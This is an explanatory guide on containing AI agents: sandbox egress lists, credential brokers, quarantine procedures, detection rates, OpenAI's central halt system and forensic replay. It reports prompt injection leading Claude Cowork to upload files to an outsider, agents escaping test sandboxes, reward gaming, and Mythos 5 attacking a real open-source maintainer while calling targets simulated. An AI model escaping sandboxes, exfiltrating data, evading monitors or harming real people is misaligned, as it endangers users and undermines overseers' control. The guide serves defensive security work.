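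The proxy has to decrypt traffic to check types and paths. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't do this and relies on the host name that the program in the sandbox supplies. Anthropic warns that the program may therefore be able to reach unlisted hosts, and recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic where this matters. But decryption breaks programs that accept only the destination's own certificate.

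Some model providers run web searches or code on their own servers at the model's request, and a proxy at the sandbox can't control the resulting traffic. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises treating these tools as network access and leaving them off in high-risk evaluations that aren't specifically about them.

### An approved destination grants every function behind it

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to work, so its list of allowed destinations includes that address. An outside party reported to Anthropic that data could leave by this route. Hidden instructions in a workspace file led Claude to upload other workspace files to Anthropic's servers under an outsider's account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the list.

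Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a domain gives the agent access to every function behind it. The shop would have the same problem with its courier. The script only needs to look up parcels, but the courier's site may also let any account holder upload customs forms. If the proxy allows the whole site, a misled agent could put customer records in a form and upload it to a stranger's account.

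Anthropic issues each Cowork virtual machine its own session token, and the repaired proxy passes a request to the API only if the request carries that token. It rejects a request that uses an outsider's key, even though the request goes to the same API. It also blocks options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic runs this proxy inside the virtual machine. Its servers couldn't do the check, because a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer. But the agent runs code in the same virtual machine, and code that took control of the guest kernel could presumably bypass the proxy. Doing the check on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, seems safer, and the source of a request could be identified there too.

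The shop can't copy this repair exactly, because it doesn't issue the courier's tokens. Its proxy could instead replace any credential in the usual field with the shop's own. METR's proxy can do this, but METR warns that a key in another part of the request still reaches the service. So the shop should also limit the script to the courier's tracking path, where there is nothing to upload.

### Credential brokers

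The courier's key is a secret that has to be stored somewhere. Conventional programs often receive keys as environment variables, settings that any code in the same environment can read. This is reasonable when a company runs only its own code there, but an agent may run code that an attacker has influenced.

Network limits alone don't prevent an agent from leaking secrets. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes tests by the company's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses. In some tests, egress controls stopped the team from sending credentials out directly, but the team could still persuade the agent to reveal them in its chat replies. NVIDIA concludes that agents should never have access to persistent secrets.

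A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the secret and adds it to approved requests. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes one built into the company's sandbox service. The agent's code sends a request without a credential. A proxy on the same machine intercepts it, runs a short function the developer wrote for that destination, adds the key and forwards the request. The function can also refuse a request or choose a different key for each sandbox.

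Cloudflare compares its broker with three common methods. An ordinary API token inside the sandbox is the simplest to set up and the least secure. An identity token, which the agent exchanges for short-lived access, is safer, but many services don't accept one. A custom proxy is the most flexible, but one that efficiently intercepts all of a sandbox's traffic is hard to build. Cloudflare's broker is a ready-made proxy of this kind. It lets developers impose limits that a service doesn't offer, such as read-only access to a site whose keys always permit changes. Although Cloudflare sells the product, the advantage follows from the design, because code in the sandbox never receives the key and so can't leak it.

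*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that keeps secrets away from the agent by running it in one container and each tool server in another. The containers have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection. A secret goes only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never to the agent's. Each agent also receives its own certificate when it starts, and the platform refuses any connection that its rules don't explicitly permit. Hard spending caps are unfinished. The paper compares Agyn's features with those of four other platforms but reports no attempt to attack it.

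Both designs fail if the service or tool returns the secret in its reply. METR warns that some web pages repeat a request's details back to the sender, which would expose the credential to the agent, so the rules should name the paths that may carry a credential.

A misled agent can still misuse a credential that it never sees, as with Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. If the shop's broker added the courier's key to every request, the agent could cancel deliveries, so the broker should add it only to requests for the status of a parcel in the current customer's order. A broker does prevent an attacker who controls the agent for ten minutes from keeping the key and using it later.

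### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends six more. Its main concern is prompt injection through content such as project files or tool output.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network connections only to known-good destinations | Mandatory | An attacker could otherwise take data or operate the machine remotely |
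| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Some files elsewhere run automatically or redirect data |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Hooks and tool servers that read them often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Other files reveal secrets and details of the machine |
| Sandbox the whole development environment | Recommended | Many products sandbox only shell commands |
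| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A flaw in a shared kernel exposes the host |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break the rules | Recommended | An attacker could reuse an earlier, legitimate approval |
| Supply only the secrets the task needs, preferably through a broker | Recommended | A compromised agent can then use only those |
| Delete or rebuild sandboxes regularly | Recommended | Old code, secrets and company data build up |

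The operating system should enforce the limits on files and network connections, because a harness can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor or control what the program does once it starts.

NVIDIA combines the controls in tiers. A company-wide list blocks the most sensitive files, and no user can override it. The agent can freely read and write files inside the workspace, except for configuration files. The company may allow a few specific operations elsewhere, such as reading one key. The sandbox refuses any other action unless the user approves it individually.

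NVIDIA's red team says that agents were harder to exploit when egress controls were in force. With those controls, the team had to work through the agent's conversation, which was slower and less reliable than a direct connection to the machine. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so this finding is based on the team's experience rather than on measurement.

The nine controls would have stopped the theft in Anthropic's February exercise, but probably not the leak through Anthropic's own API. In the leak, the files were in the workspace, the destination was trusted, and the key belonged to the attacker. A company that follows the list still has to check what each approved destination allows.

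### Checking the boundary before a run

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that some tests of Claude had internet access by mistake. Looking for such mistakes afterwards is unreliable. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

Some tools run even when the intended protection is missing. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start. *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes similar behaviour for agents on GitLab's software platform, unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. Anthropic's runtime starts with built-in restrictions if the user's default settings file doesn't exist, so a normal start doesn't prove that it loaded the intended rules. METR's strict level is safer in this respect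 because it won't run if any of its controls is missing.

An organisation can check a boundary in stages:

1. **Read the final settings.** Several files may contribute to them, and one can override another. METR tells its users to confirm that the resulting list contains only the intended destinations, and in particular no entry that opens the whole internet.
2. **Try actions that should fail.** A developer's tool, claude-sandbox's *Verification checks*, runs 18 pass-or-fail tests and then ten attempts to break out. Any failure produces an error that can stop an automated process from continuing.
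3. **Have the model look for weaknesses.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners who run cybersecurity tests to do this before an evaluation. The model first examines the settings and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the trial has no internet access and ideally takes place inside a second sandbox.
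4. **Confirm that the task is possible.** Agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task has no solution, which makes them more likely to go beyond what anyone intended.
5. **Start with one small run.** METR recommends this because many of its platform's refusals appear only when an evaluation starts.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to write network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If such a claim is wrong, the model may mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

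METR's platform doesn't yet test for escapes automatically before a run, so its users have to do some of this testing themselves. Even a thorough check covers only the connections that someone thinks to test, and staff may not think of a logging service as a possible escape route. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections for measurements, logs and logins, and that its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one.

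The shop's check can be much simpler. Each time the case agent's sandbox starts, a short program could try to contact an unlisted address, open another customer's file and write outside the results folder. If any attempt succeeds, the sandbox shuts down. The program should also confirm that it can look up a test parcel, because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the other three tests.

### Blocked work and the pressure to widen the list

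Strict limits break legitimate work, often in ways that are hard to diagnose. Downloading a model from Hugging Face also requires access to other hosts with unrelated names. If an evaluator leaves one off the list of approved hosts, METR's platform reports no error of its own, and the agent sees only a failed connection. Some programs ignore the proxy's settings, so they can't reach even the approved hosts. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside.

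Strict settings can also slow an agent down. On one of METR's most restricted configurations, each program has to wait for the system to record its start. In a test on half a processor, a loop started about 35 programs a second, compared with about 410 on a more open configuration. At those rates, a build that starts 10,000 small programs one after another would take nearly five minutes instead of 24 seconds. The difference shrinks when many programs start in parallel. At a much larger scale, OpenAI says securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

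Each failure gives someone a reason to widen the list. A user who approves a host in Claude Code can allow it permanently, so the list may keep growing and never shrink. Docker's *Policies* describes two starting points for its sandboxes. "Balanced" permits package managers and code-hosting sites, among others, while "Locked Down" permits only what the user adds. Balanced avoids many failed installations, but it includes the kind of broad site that Docker warns about, where strangers can publish material. Docker also logs blocked requests, which helps an administrator see what to add, but a misled agent may have tried to reach places that its task doesn't require.

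Companies can avoid some of this pressure by closing the network once a sandbox has downloaded the packages it needs. Cloudflare's service and Sandlock both allow this. Installing a package can run its author's code, so NVIDIA recommends using only vetted sources. Adding customers' files and access to the broker only after the network has closed is also safer, because a malicious package then has nothing to send while the network is open. If an agent needs web pages, stored copies may be enough. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved pages for its models to browse. Saved pages wouldn't help the shop's script, because a saved tracking page doesn't show where a parcel is today.

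Who may widen the list also matters. Devin, a coding agent, lets an administrator set a list of domains that replaces the user's. Claude Code by default combines the writable folders an administrator permits with those a user adds, which is more convenient but lets users extend the boundary. The shop's script needs only one outside destination, so the shop can let only an administrator change the list. If the courier moves its tracking service to a new address, lookups will fail and staff will have to check parcels by hand until the administrator updates the list.

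## Quarantining a suspicious agent

Checks before a run can't catch a problem that starts during it. Suppose that at 10:04 a.m., copy 2 of the shop's payment agent requests refunds on three orders that nobody has complained about. The payment service refuses all three. The agent may be following a planted instruction, or a fault in the harness may have mixed up the order numbers. Staff can't tell yet, and the agent still has working credentials and other refunds in its queue.

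Quarantine means cutting a suspicious agent off from other systems while keeping its state for examination. The state includes the model's context, the agent's files and any programs it has started. Four simpler measures each do only part of this:

| Measure | Does the agent keep running? | Do its credentials still work? | What happens to its state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No | Yes | It stays in memory |
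| Terminating | No | Yes, until they expire | Anything not saved elsewhere disappears |
| Revoking credentials | Yes | No, once services know of the revocation | The agent can still change it |
| Rolling back | Yes, as an earlier version | Yes, unless someone replaces them | The earlier version may overwrite it |
| Quarantine | No, or only in isolation | No | Investigators can examine it |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can recover by rolling back to one that behaved well. Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview in February 2026, discarding three days of training after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. But a rollback can't reverse a refund that has already gone out, and the same email may mislead the restored agent.

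### Stopping execution and revoking authority

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Terminating a task might not invalidate a token another service holds, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

If the shop only terminates copy 2, a 15-minute token issued at 10:00 still works until 10:15 for any sub-agent or attacker who has it. Queued refunds may also go out, because the software that processes them doesn't need to check whether the agent is still running. If the shop only revokes the token, the payment provider will probably complete any refund it has already accepted. A script in the agent's sandbox can also keep changing local files, which requires no token.

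OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. If only copy 2 looks suspicious, the shop can block that copy's identity and leave the other three running. If the fault seems to be in a tool that all four copies use, disabling the tool makes more sense.

### The sequence for a payment agent

The shop's staff, or software acting for them, could quarantine copy 2 as follows:

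1. **Freeze it from outside.** The host suspends every process in the sandbox, so nothing depends on the agent obeying an instruction to stop. If the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, the shop has to freeze that too, or the model can still request tools.
2. **Block its network.** The proxy and the gateways drop all traffic to and from the agent. If someone resumes it by accident, it can't contact anything.
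3. **Revoke its tokens.** The authorisation server stops issuing and renewing tokens for copy 2. The payment service also refuses the agent's identifier, since a service that checks tokens by itself may accept an old one until it expires.
4. **Find its sub-agents and queued work.** Staff search the logs for everything copy 2 started or handed on. They freeze its sub-agents, revoke derived tokens and hold its queued refunds.
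5. **Isolate the memory it wrote.** Other agents lose access to any notes copy 2 has saved since it last behaved normally. Nobody deletes the notes, because they may explain what happened.
6. **Preserve its state.** The host copies the sandbox's memory and disk to storage that no agent can change, along with the logs, for forensic review. The copy may contain customers' data and secrets, so few people should have access to it.

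Freezing the agent comes first because a running agent can respond to every later step. If the shop revokes the tokens first, the agent's next request fails, and the agent may look for another route or overwrite files while trying to fix the fault. If staff search for sub-agents first, the agent can create new ones during the search.

Copying the state of a running agent also takes time. If the copy takes two minutes and the case agent keeps making ten calls a second, it can read 1,200 more customer files before anyone stops it. The notes in the agent's memory pose a slower danger. If the shop starts a replacement before isolating them, the replacement may read a planted instruction and go wrong in the same way.

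If the shop has automated steps 2 to 4, it should run them at the same time, because a sub-agent with its own token keeps working while its parent is frozen. Freezing an agent can interrupt a refund halfway, and the shop should handle that refund like a request that timed out.

### When to terminate at once

Killing the process loses the contents of its memory, including any programs that exist only there. It is still the right choice if the agent is doing serious harm and the shop can't quickly freeze it or cut its network. For example, if the case agent is sending customers' files to a stranger and the freeze command fails, every second spent saving evidence exposes more people. If the agent may have taken control of its host, staff should switch off the machine or disconnect it from outside, because the freeze depends on the host's software.

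Terminating the agent destroys less evidence if the harness already sends its records to separate storage. A log of the model's inputs, tool calls and results would survive, and may be enough to explain a false refund. The shop still has to revoke the tokens afterwards.

### Signals of a compromised agent

Some signals are violations of fixed rules. For example, a payment agent should never contact an unlisted address or present a token issued to another agent. Such violations rarely happen by accident, but fixed rules miss any behavior that nobody thought to prohibit.

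The six agencies also suggest comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions, its current goal with the approved one, its own reports with the system's logs, and its behaviour with a baseline. They note that unusually poor performance can be a sign of compromise. In the shop, a payment agent that normally issues ten refunds a day would depart from its baseline if it suddenly issued forty, but an honest agent could do the same after a product recall.

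Baselines also miss some attacks. The agencies warn that a thief who uses an agent's stolen credentials can look normal to detection software. A fraudster who sends one false complaint a week would barely change the shop's refund figures.

People can misinterpret a correct alert. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found it had misinterpreted some alerts about outside access. When an agent hadn't obtained the information it was seeking, OpenAI took this as evidence that the attempt had failed, although requests had left the sandbox. Responders need to know whether a control blocked the action, and the agent's success or failure at its task doesn't show that.

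### False alarms and the graded response

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if compromised agents are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are compromised, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 112 is real, and the detector misses one compromised run. If the shop does 100,000 runs a year, staff will see nearly three false alarms a day and a real one about every six weeks, and they may well get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, though it doesn't say whether earlier false alarms were the reason.

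The true rate for ordinary business agents is unknown, and the assumed 10 in 100,000 may be high. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude reached real systems in six of the more than 141,000 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about 4 in 100,000. Those tests were cybersecurity exercises, which Anthropic considers unusually likely to produce such behaviour. But Anthropic's review missed at least one incident, and strangers have more reason to attack a shop that pays refunds than a test environment.

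Running a second check on each alarm raises the share of alarms that are real. If it also catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones remain. But the two checks together miss nearly two of the ten compromised runs instead of one. Two checks based on similar models will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

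OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (unit of text) it produces. They pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

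The shop can also respond in stages. Suppose a needless quarantine costs it €50 in staff time and late refunds. The single detector raises 111 false alarms for every real one, so catching one compromised agent costs about €5,550 in needless quarantines, more than half of the €10,000 that one copy could lose in a day. If the shop first only requires staff to approve the flagged copy's refunds for an hour, at a cost of €5 per alarm, the false alarms cost €555 instead.

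The automatic restrictions that the six agencies recommend fit this approach, as do their proposed designs that keep some functions working when others fail. The agencies don't specify the levels, but the shop might use these:

| Evidence | Response for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| One weak signal, such as an unusual number of refunds | Staff approve each refund, and the agent can't create sub-agents |
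| A second check agrees, or a different signal appears | The agent loses its refund permission but can still look up payments |
| The agent breaks a fixed boundary, such as by using another agent's token | Full quarantine |

The first restriction should remove the permissions that could do the most harm, since leaving them in place only delays the response. For the case agent, that means blocking outside contact and limiting the agent to the current customer's file, because an agent that can read every file can do damage without moving any money.

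### Whether software should order a quarantine

Software can quarantine an agent before a person has opened the alert. At ten calls a second, an agent makes 1,800 calls in three minutes, so even a short wait for a human decision can allow a lot of damage. But an automatic quarantine can also stop legitimate work, and an attacker may trigger one deliberately. A fraudster who can't get a refund might send the shop emails designed to look like attacks until every copy of the mail agent is in quarantine and customers with real complaints get no answer.

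OpenAI's guide for companies would restrict automatic responses to containment measures with well-defined limits that the organisation has approved in advance. People should decide how to handle serious or ambiguous incidents. This leaves room to automate actions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be mistakes, such as holding a refund for an hour, but probably not shutting down all customer service.

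To make provocation less useful, the shop can quarantine the suspicious email and the copy that read it, then start a fresh copy for other customers. If several copies trigger alarms within an hour, software could alert staff and switch customers to an ordinary web form. Payment agents need a stricter rule under which refunds wait if all four trigger alarms, because a late refund does less harm than an unlimited series of false ones. As with changes to an agent's powers during a run, software should be able to tighten these limits but not lift them without a person's approval.

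Anthropic automates the response in its own cybersecurity tests. After the incidents it disclosed in July 2026, it built a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

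A false alarm here interrupts one test run, which Anthropic can repeat, so automatic termination is easier to justify than for the refund shop. Anthropic also asks outside partners to run a monitor that is given the permitted scope of each test, and to end the test if the model exceeds that scope. Its announcement doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates.

Ending runs is more complicated during training. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor catches it, it may learn to avoid detection rather than the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training environments to avoid giving the model this incentive, but doesn't explain how.

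### OpenAI's central halt

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot despite its sandbox restrictions. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* says the run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

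In August, OpenAI said staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is sensible when a pause does little harm. The September run suggests that such a rule also needs a working stop mechanism and staff who know when to use it.

On 9 November, the company announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI included the same limit in its OpenAI statement on managing frontier risk later that month. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

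1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives a unique identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache that OpenAI uses to handle the volume of checks. An engine can presumably reuse the result of a recent check until it expires, so a stopped job may keep running until then. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

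Researchers write and frequently change the code for their own jobs, so OpenAI put the check in the inference engines, where a faulty job can't bypass the order. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. This is the safer default for research, but a single failure can halt every job that depends on the system.

Control Room cuts off an agent's access to its model but does not quarantine the agent. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may keep running after it loses that access. A script the model wrote earlier could still be running, possibly with a valid token. OpenAI needs its network limits and other controls to deal with such scripts and tokens.

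### Published detection and containment times

Few organisations publish how long they take to detect and contain a misbehaving agent. OpenAI's figures mix targets with results from individual incidents:

| What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|
| Target for an alert once monitoring has picked up a concern | 30 minutes |
| September incident: outside contact to alert | About 15 minutes |
| September incident: alert to human review | 3 minutes |
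| September incident: delay before someone stopped the run | About 2.5 hours |
| Control Room: stop order to end of model output | At most 35 seconds |
| June incident: unauthorised access to discovery | 54 days |

Mediafax reports that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. A 35-second halt would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. In September, detection was fairly quick and most of the delay came afterwards. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to give some similar cases the expected severity, so 15 minutes may not be typical.

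CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, or said how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. Without those figures, other companies can't tell how often a realistic detector would interrupt their jobs needlessly.

A company can measure its own response by running drills. OpenAI recommends them before an agent receives broad autonomy, including one with a compromised capability and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The shop could have a test agent request a forbidden refund, then time the alert, the freeze, the first refusal of the agent's token and the discovery of its last sub-agent. The slowest of these matters most, because a sub-agent can keep acting until staff find it.

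### Resuming work after a quarantine

OpenAI advises companies to document in advance what they require before an agent can resume. The shop shouldn't unfreeze copy 2, because its context may still contain the planted instruction. It can start a new copy with new tokens and without the isolated notes. It also has to hold back the refund proposals that copy 2 was processing, since they could mislead the new copy. OpenAI took a similar approach after the September incident. Mediafax reports that the company won't resume training the model involved and plans to start a new run with additional tests.

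## Forensic review of a quarantined agent

A new copy of the payment agent may repeat copy 2's mistake if the shop doesn't find out what went wrong. A forensic review has to answer four questions:

1. What happened? Copy 2 requested refunds on three orders that nobody had complained about. Reviewers also check whether any similar request succeeded earlier.
2. What caused it? The main candidates are a planted instruction, a fault in the harness and an error by the model.
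3. Under whose authority did the agent act? Token records show which refunds the refund desk had authorised.
4. What else is affected? The other three copies share copy 2's model, instructions and tools, and may have read the same notes.

OpenAI advises responders to distinguish an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised effect that occurred. It bases severity on what changed, what is still active and whether other agents are exposed. The payment service refused all three refunds, so the shop lost no money on them. The incident would be more serious if the same cause had affected refunds that the service accepted.

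### What each kind of evidence can show

A forensic review of a quarantined agent needs records from more than one source. According to OpenAI, gateway records show what the agent attempted and with what authority, while records from its machine help establish the state it was in. The harness's records can help explain why it acted.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
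| Prompts and retrieved content | What the model read before it acted | Which part influenced it |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent requested and what came back | Whether an outside system really changed as reported |
| Gateway records | Which requests arrived and which the gateway refused | Anything that took another route |
| Token records | Which agent received authority, from whom and until when | Who used a stolen bearer token |
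| Memory notes | Text that could have carried an instruction between tasks | Where the text came from, if it has no label |
| Files | What the agent and its scripts left behind | Data that existed only in memory |
| Container snapshot | Running programs and their memory at one moment | What happened earlier, if no trace remains |
| Exact model and settings | What reviewers need to run to repeat the task | Why the model made its choice |

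Reviewers can narrow down the cause by comparing records. If, for example, the gateway recorded a refund proposal for order 4417 but the harness gave the model order 4471, the harness is at fault. If the model received the right number but requested a refund on another order, reviewers should look at the model and the rest of its context. If the proposal was already wrong at the gateway, the problem began with the case agent or earlier.

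Anthropic warns that after hostile text has steered an agent into sending out data, the log of tool calls shows only a successful, authorised call. The shop therefore needs to keep a record of what the agent read as well as what it did.

The shop should also record the exact model version, not just the model's name, along with the instructions, the tool descriptions and the settings that control randomness, because a provider may update or withdraw a model. If the provider no longer offers that version, reviewers can test only a substitute.

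### Checkpointing a running container

A copy of the disk misses a script that the agent ran without saving. A checkpoint captures the running container, including its memory, so that reviewers can study it or restart it elsewhere. On Linux, a tool called CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) does this in four steps:

1. It stops the container's processes so that they can't change anything during the copy.
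2. It inserts a small piece of code into each process to read its memory from the inside.
3. It writes the memory, the list of open files, the processor's state and the relationships between processes to a set of files.
4. It removes its code and either ends the processes or lets them continue.

Kubernetes, a widely used container manager, added forensic checkpointing in 2022. An administrator requests a checkpoint from the program that manages the machine's containers, and that program saves it as an archive. The original container then keeps running, with no sign that it was copied. That suits an investigator who wants to watch an intruder, but the shop wants copy 2 to stay stopped. Its staff should therefore shut the container down once the complete archive is safely stored.

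Reviewers should open the archive on an isolated machine. A restarted container resumes in the middle of its task, so it must not have a route to the real payment service. It may soon behave differently from the original because its connections have closed and its tokens have expired.

The archive doesn't contain the language model if a provider runs the model on its own servers. CRIU also can't capture the inside of a microVM from the host. Firecracker and gVisor have their own snapshot functions.

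### Hash chains and altered logs

An agent or an intruder with access to a log could change it to hide an action. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value that almost certainly changes if the data does. Each value in the chain depends on the new entry and the value before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i).

A toy function shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the refund in euros, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0. Suppose someone changes the first of three refunds from €150 to €50:

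| Entry | Original refund | Original hash | Refund after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €150 | 150 | €50 | 50 |
| 2 | €40 | 702 | €40 | 593 |
| 3 | €90 | 915 | €90 | 527 |

Entries 2 and 3 are the same as before, but their hashes have changed. If the log still contains the original hashes, the mismatch appears at entry 1. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, because with the toy version anyone could easily find another set of refunds that gives 915.

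Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash in the chain, so the shop has to keep the latest hash somewhere that person can't change, such as a separate company's storage. Reviewers can then see that the rewritten log's final hash, 527, doesn't match the saved 915. If the shop saves the latest hash once a minute, an intruder can still rewrite up to a minute of entries undetected. Deleting the last entries also leaves a valid chain, so reviewers need the saved hash to notice that the log is too short.

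A valid chain doesn't prove that the entries are true. If the harness recorded a false refund amount, the chain preserves the false amount. It also can't reveal an action that was never recorded.

### Repeating the task many times

NIST's 2006 guide to forensics in incident response, SP 800-86, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. These stages also suit an agent, but analysis is harder because a language model may act differently each time an investigator runs it on the same input, while an ordinary program usually gives the same result. The software that runs the model normally chooses among possible words at random, and small differences in calculation can change the output even with that randomness turned off.

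Reviewers therefore repeat the task many times and count the results. Suppose copy 2 makes a false refund request in 30 of 50 replays, but in only 2 of 50 after the reviewers remove one note from its memory. The note clearly contributed, but it can't be the only cause. The rate with the note is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss in replays. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that 50 replays all look normal is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so a clean set of replays doesn't show that the original log was wrong.

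A replay also needs simulated versions of the real services. Recorded replies work until the agent makes a request it didn't make the first time. New requests need new replies, which Anthropic used a Claude model to supply when it investigated its own incidents. The simulated replies can't match the original environment perfectly, and a replay that starts late in a task includes any earlier bad behaviour. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between edited and unedited replays than in any single rate, because an error in how it classifies the results is likely to affect both.

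### The AI Security Institute's investigation

A large review by AISI shows how replay can help. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

Automated scans and expert reading of the transcripts then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

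AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and hadn't specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. The agents could reach real people, but nobody had authorised them to target any. It was unclear why the agents overstepped. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain their behaviour.

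In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model behaved in simulated versions of the original test. According to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

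The edits didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning often claimed, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. These mistakes all allowed the attack to continue, and the researchers never found it wrongly arguing that a target was real. They found similar problems in other companies' models.

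Anthropic replayed the incident itself. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% rate applies only to that decision point. Of Mythos 5's 43 original runs of the task, 9 (21%) included any unsanctioned action.

Anthropic's results seem to conflict with AISI's on whether warnings help. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the 83% fell to 13% when, before the attack began, Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn of harm to real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. AISI may have started its replays when the model was already committed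 to the attack, or the wording of the warnings may have mattered. Either way, reviewers who replay from only one point could misjudge whether a warning works.

Simulation also makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that describes a replay as simulated is correct. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying its own simulated results to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This looks safer for a reviewer, because the model also excused its behaviour as simulated in the original incident, which involved real people.

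### Why stated reasoning may not be the cause

Many models write out reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not explain their actions. When Anthropic first disclosed, in July 2026, that Claude had attacked real systems during tests, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. Anthropic later withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

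Anthropic changed its mind after testing the reasoning in the most serious of those cases, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Reviewers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence but didn't do so during the task.

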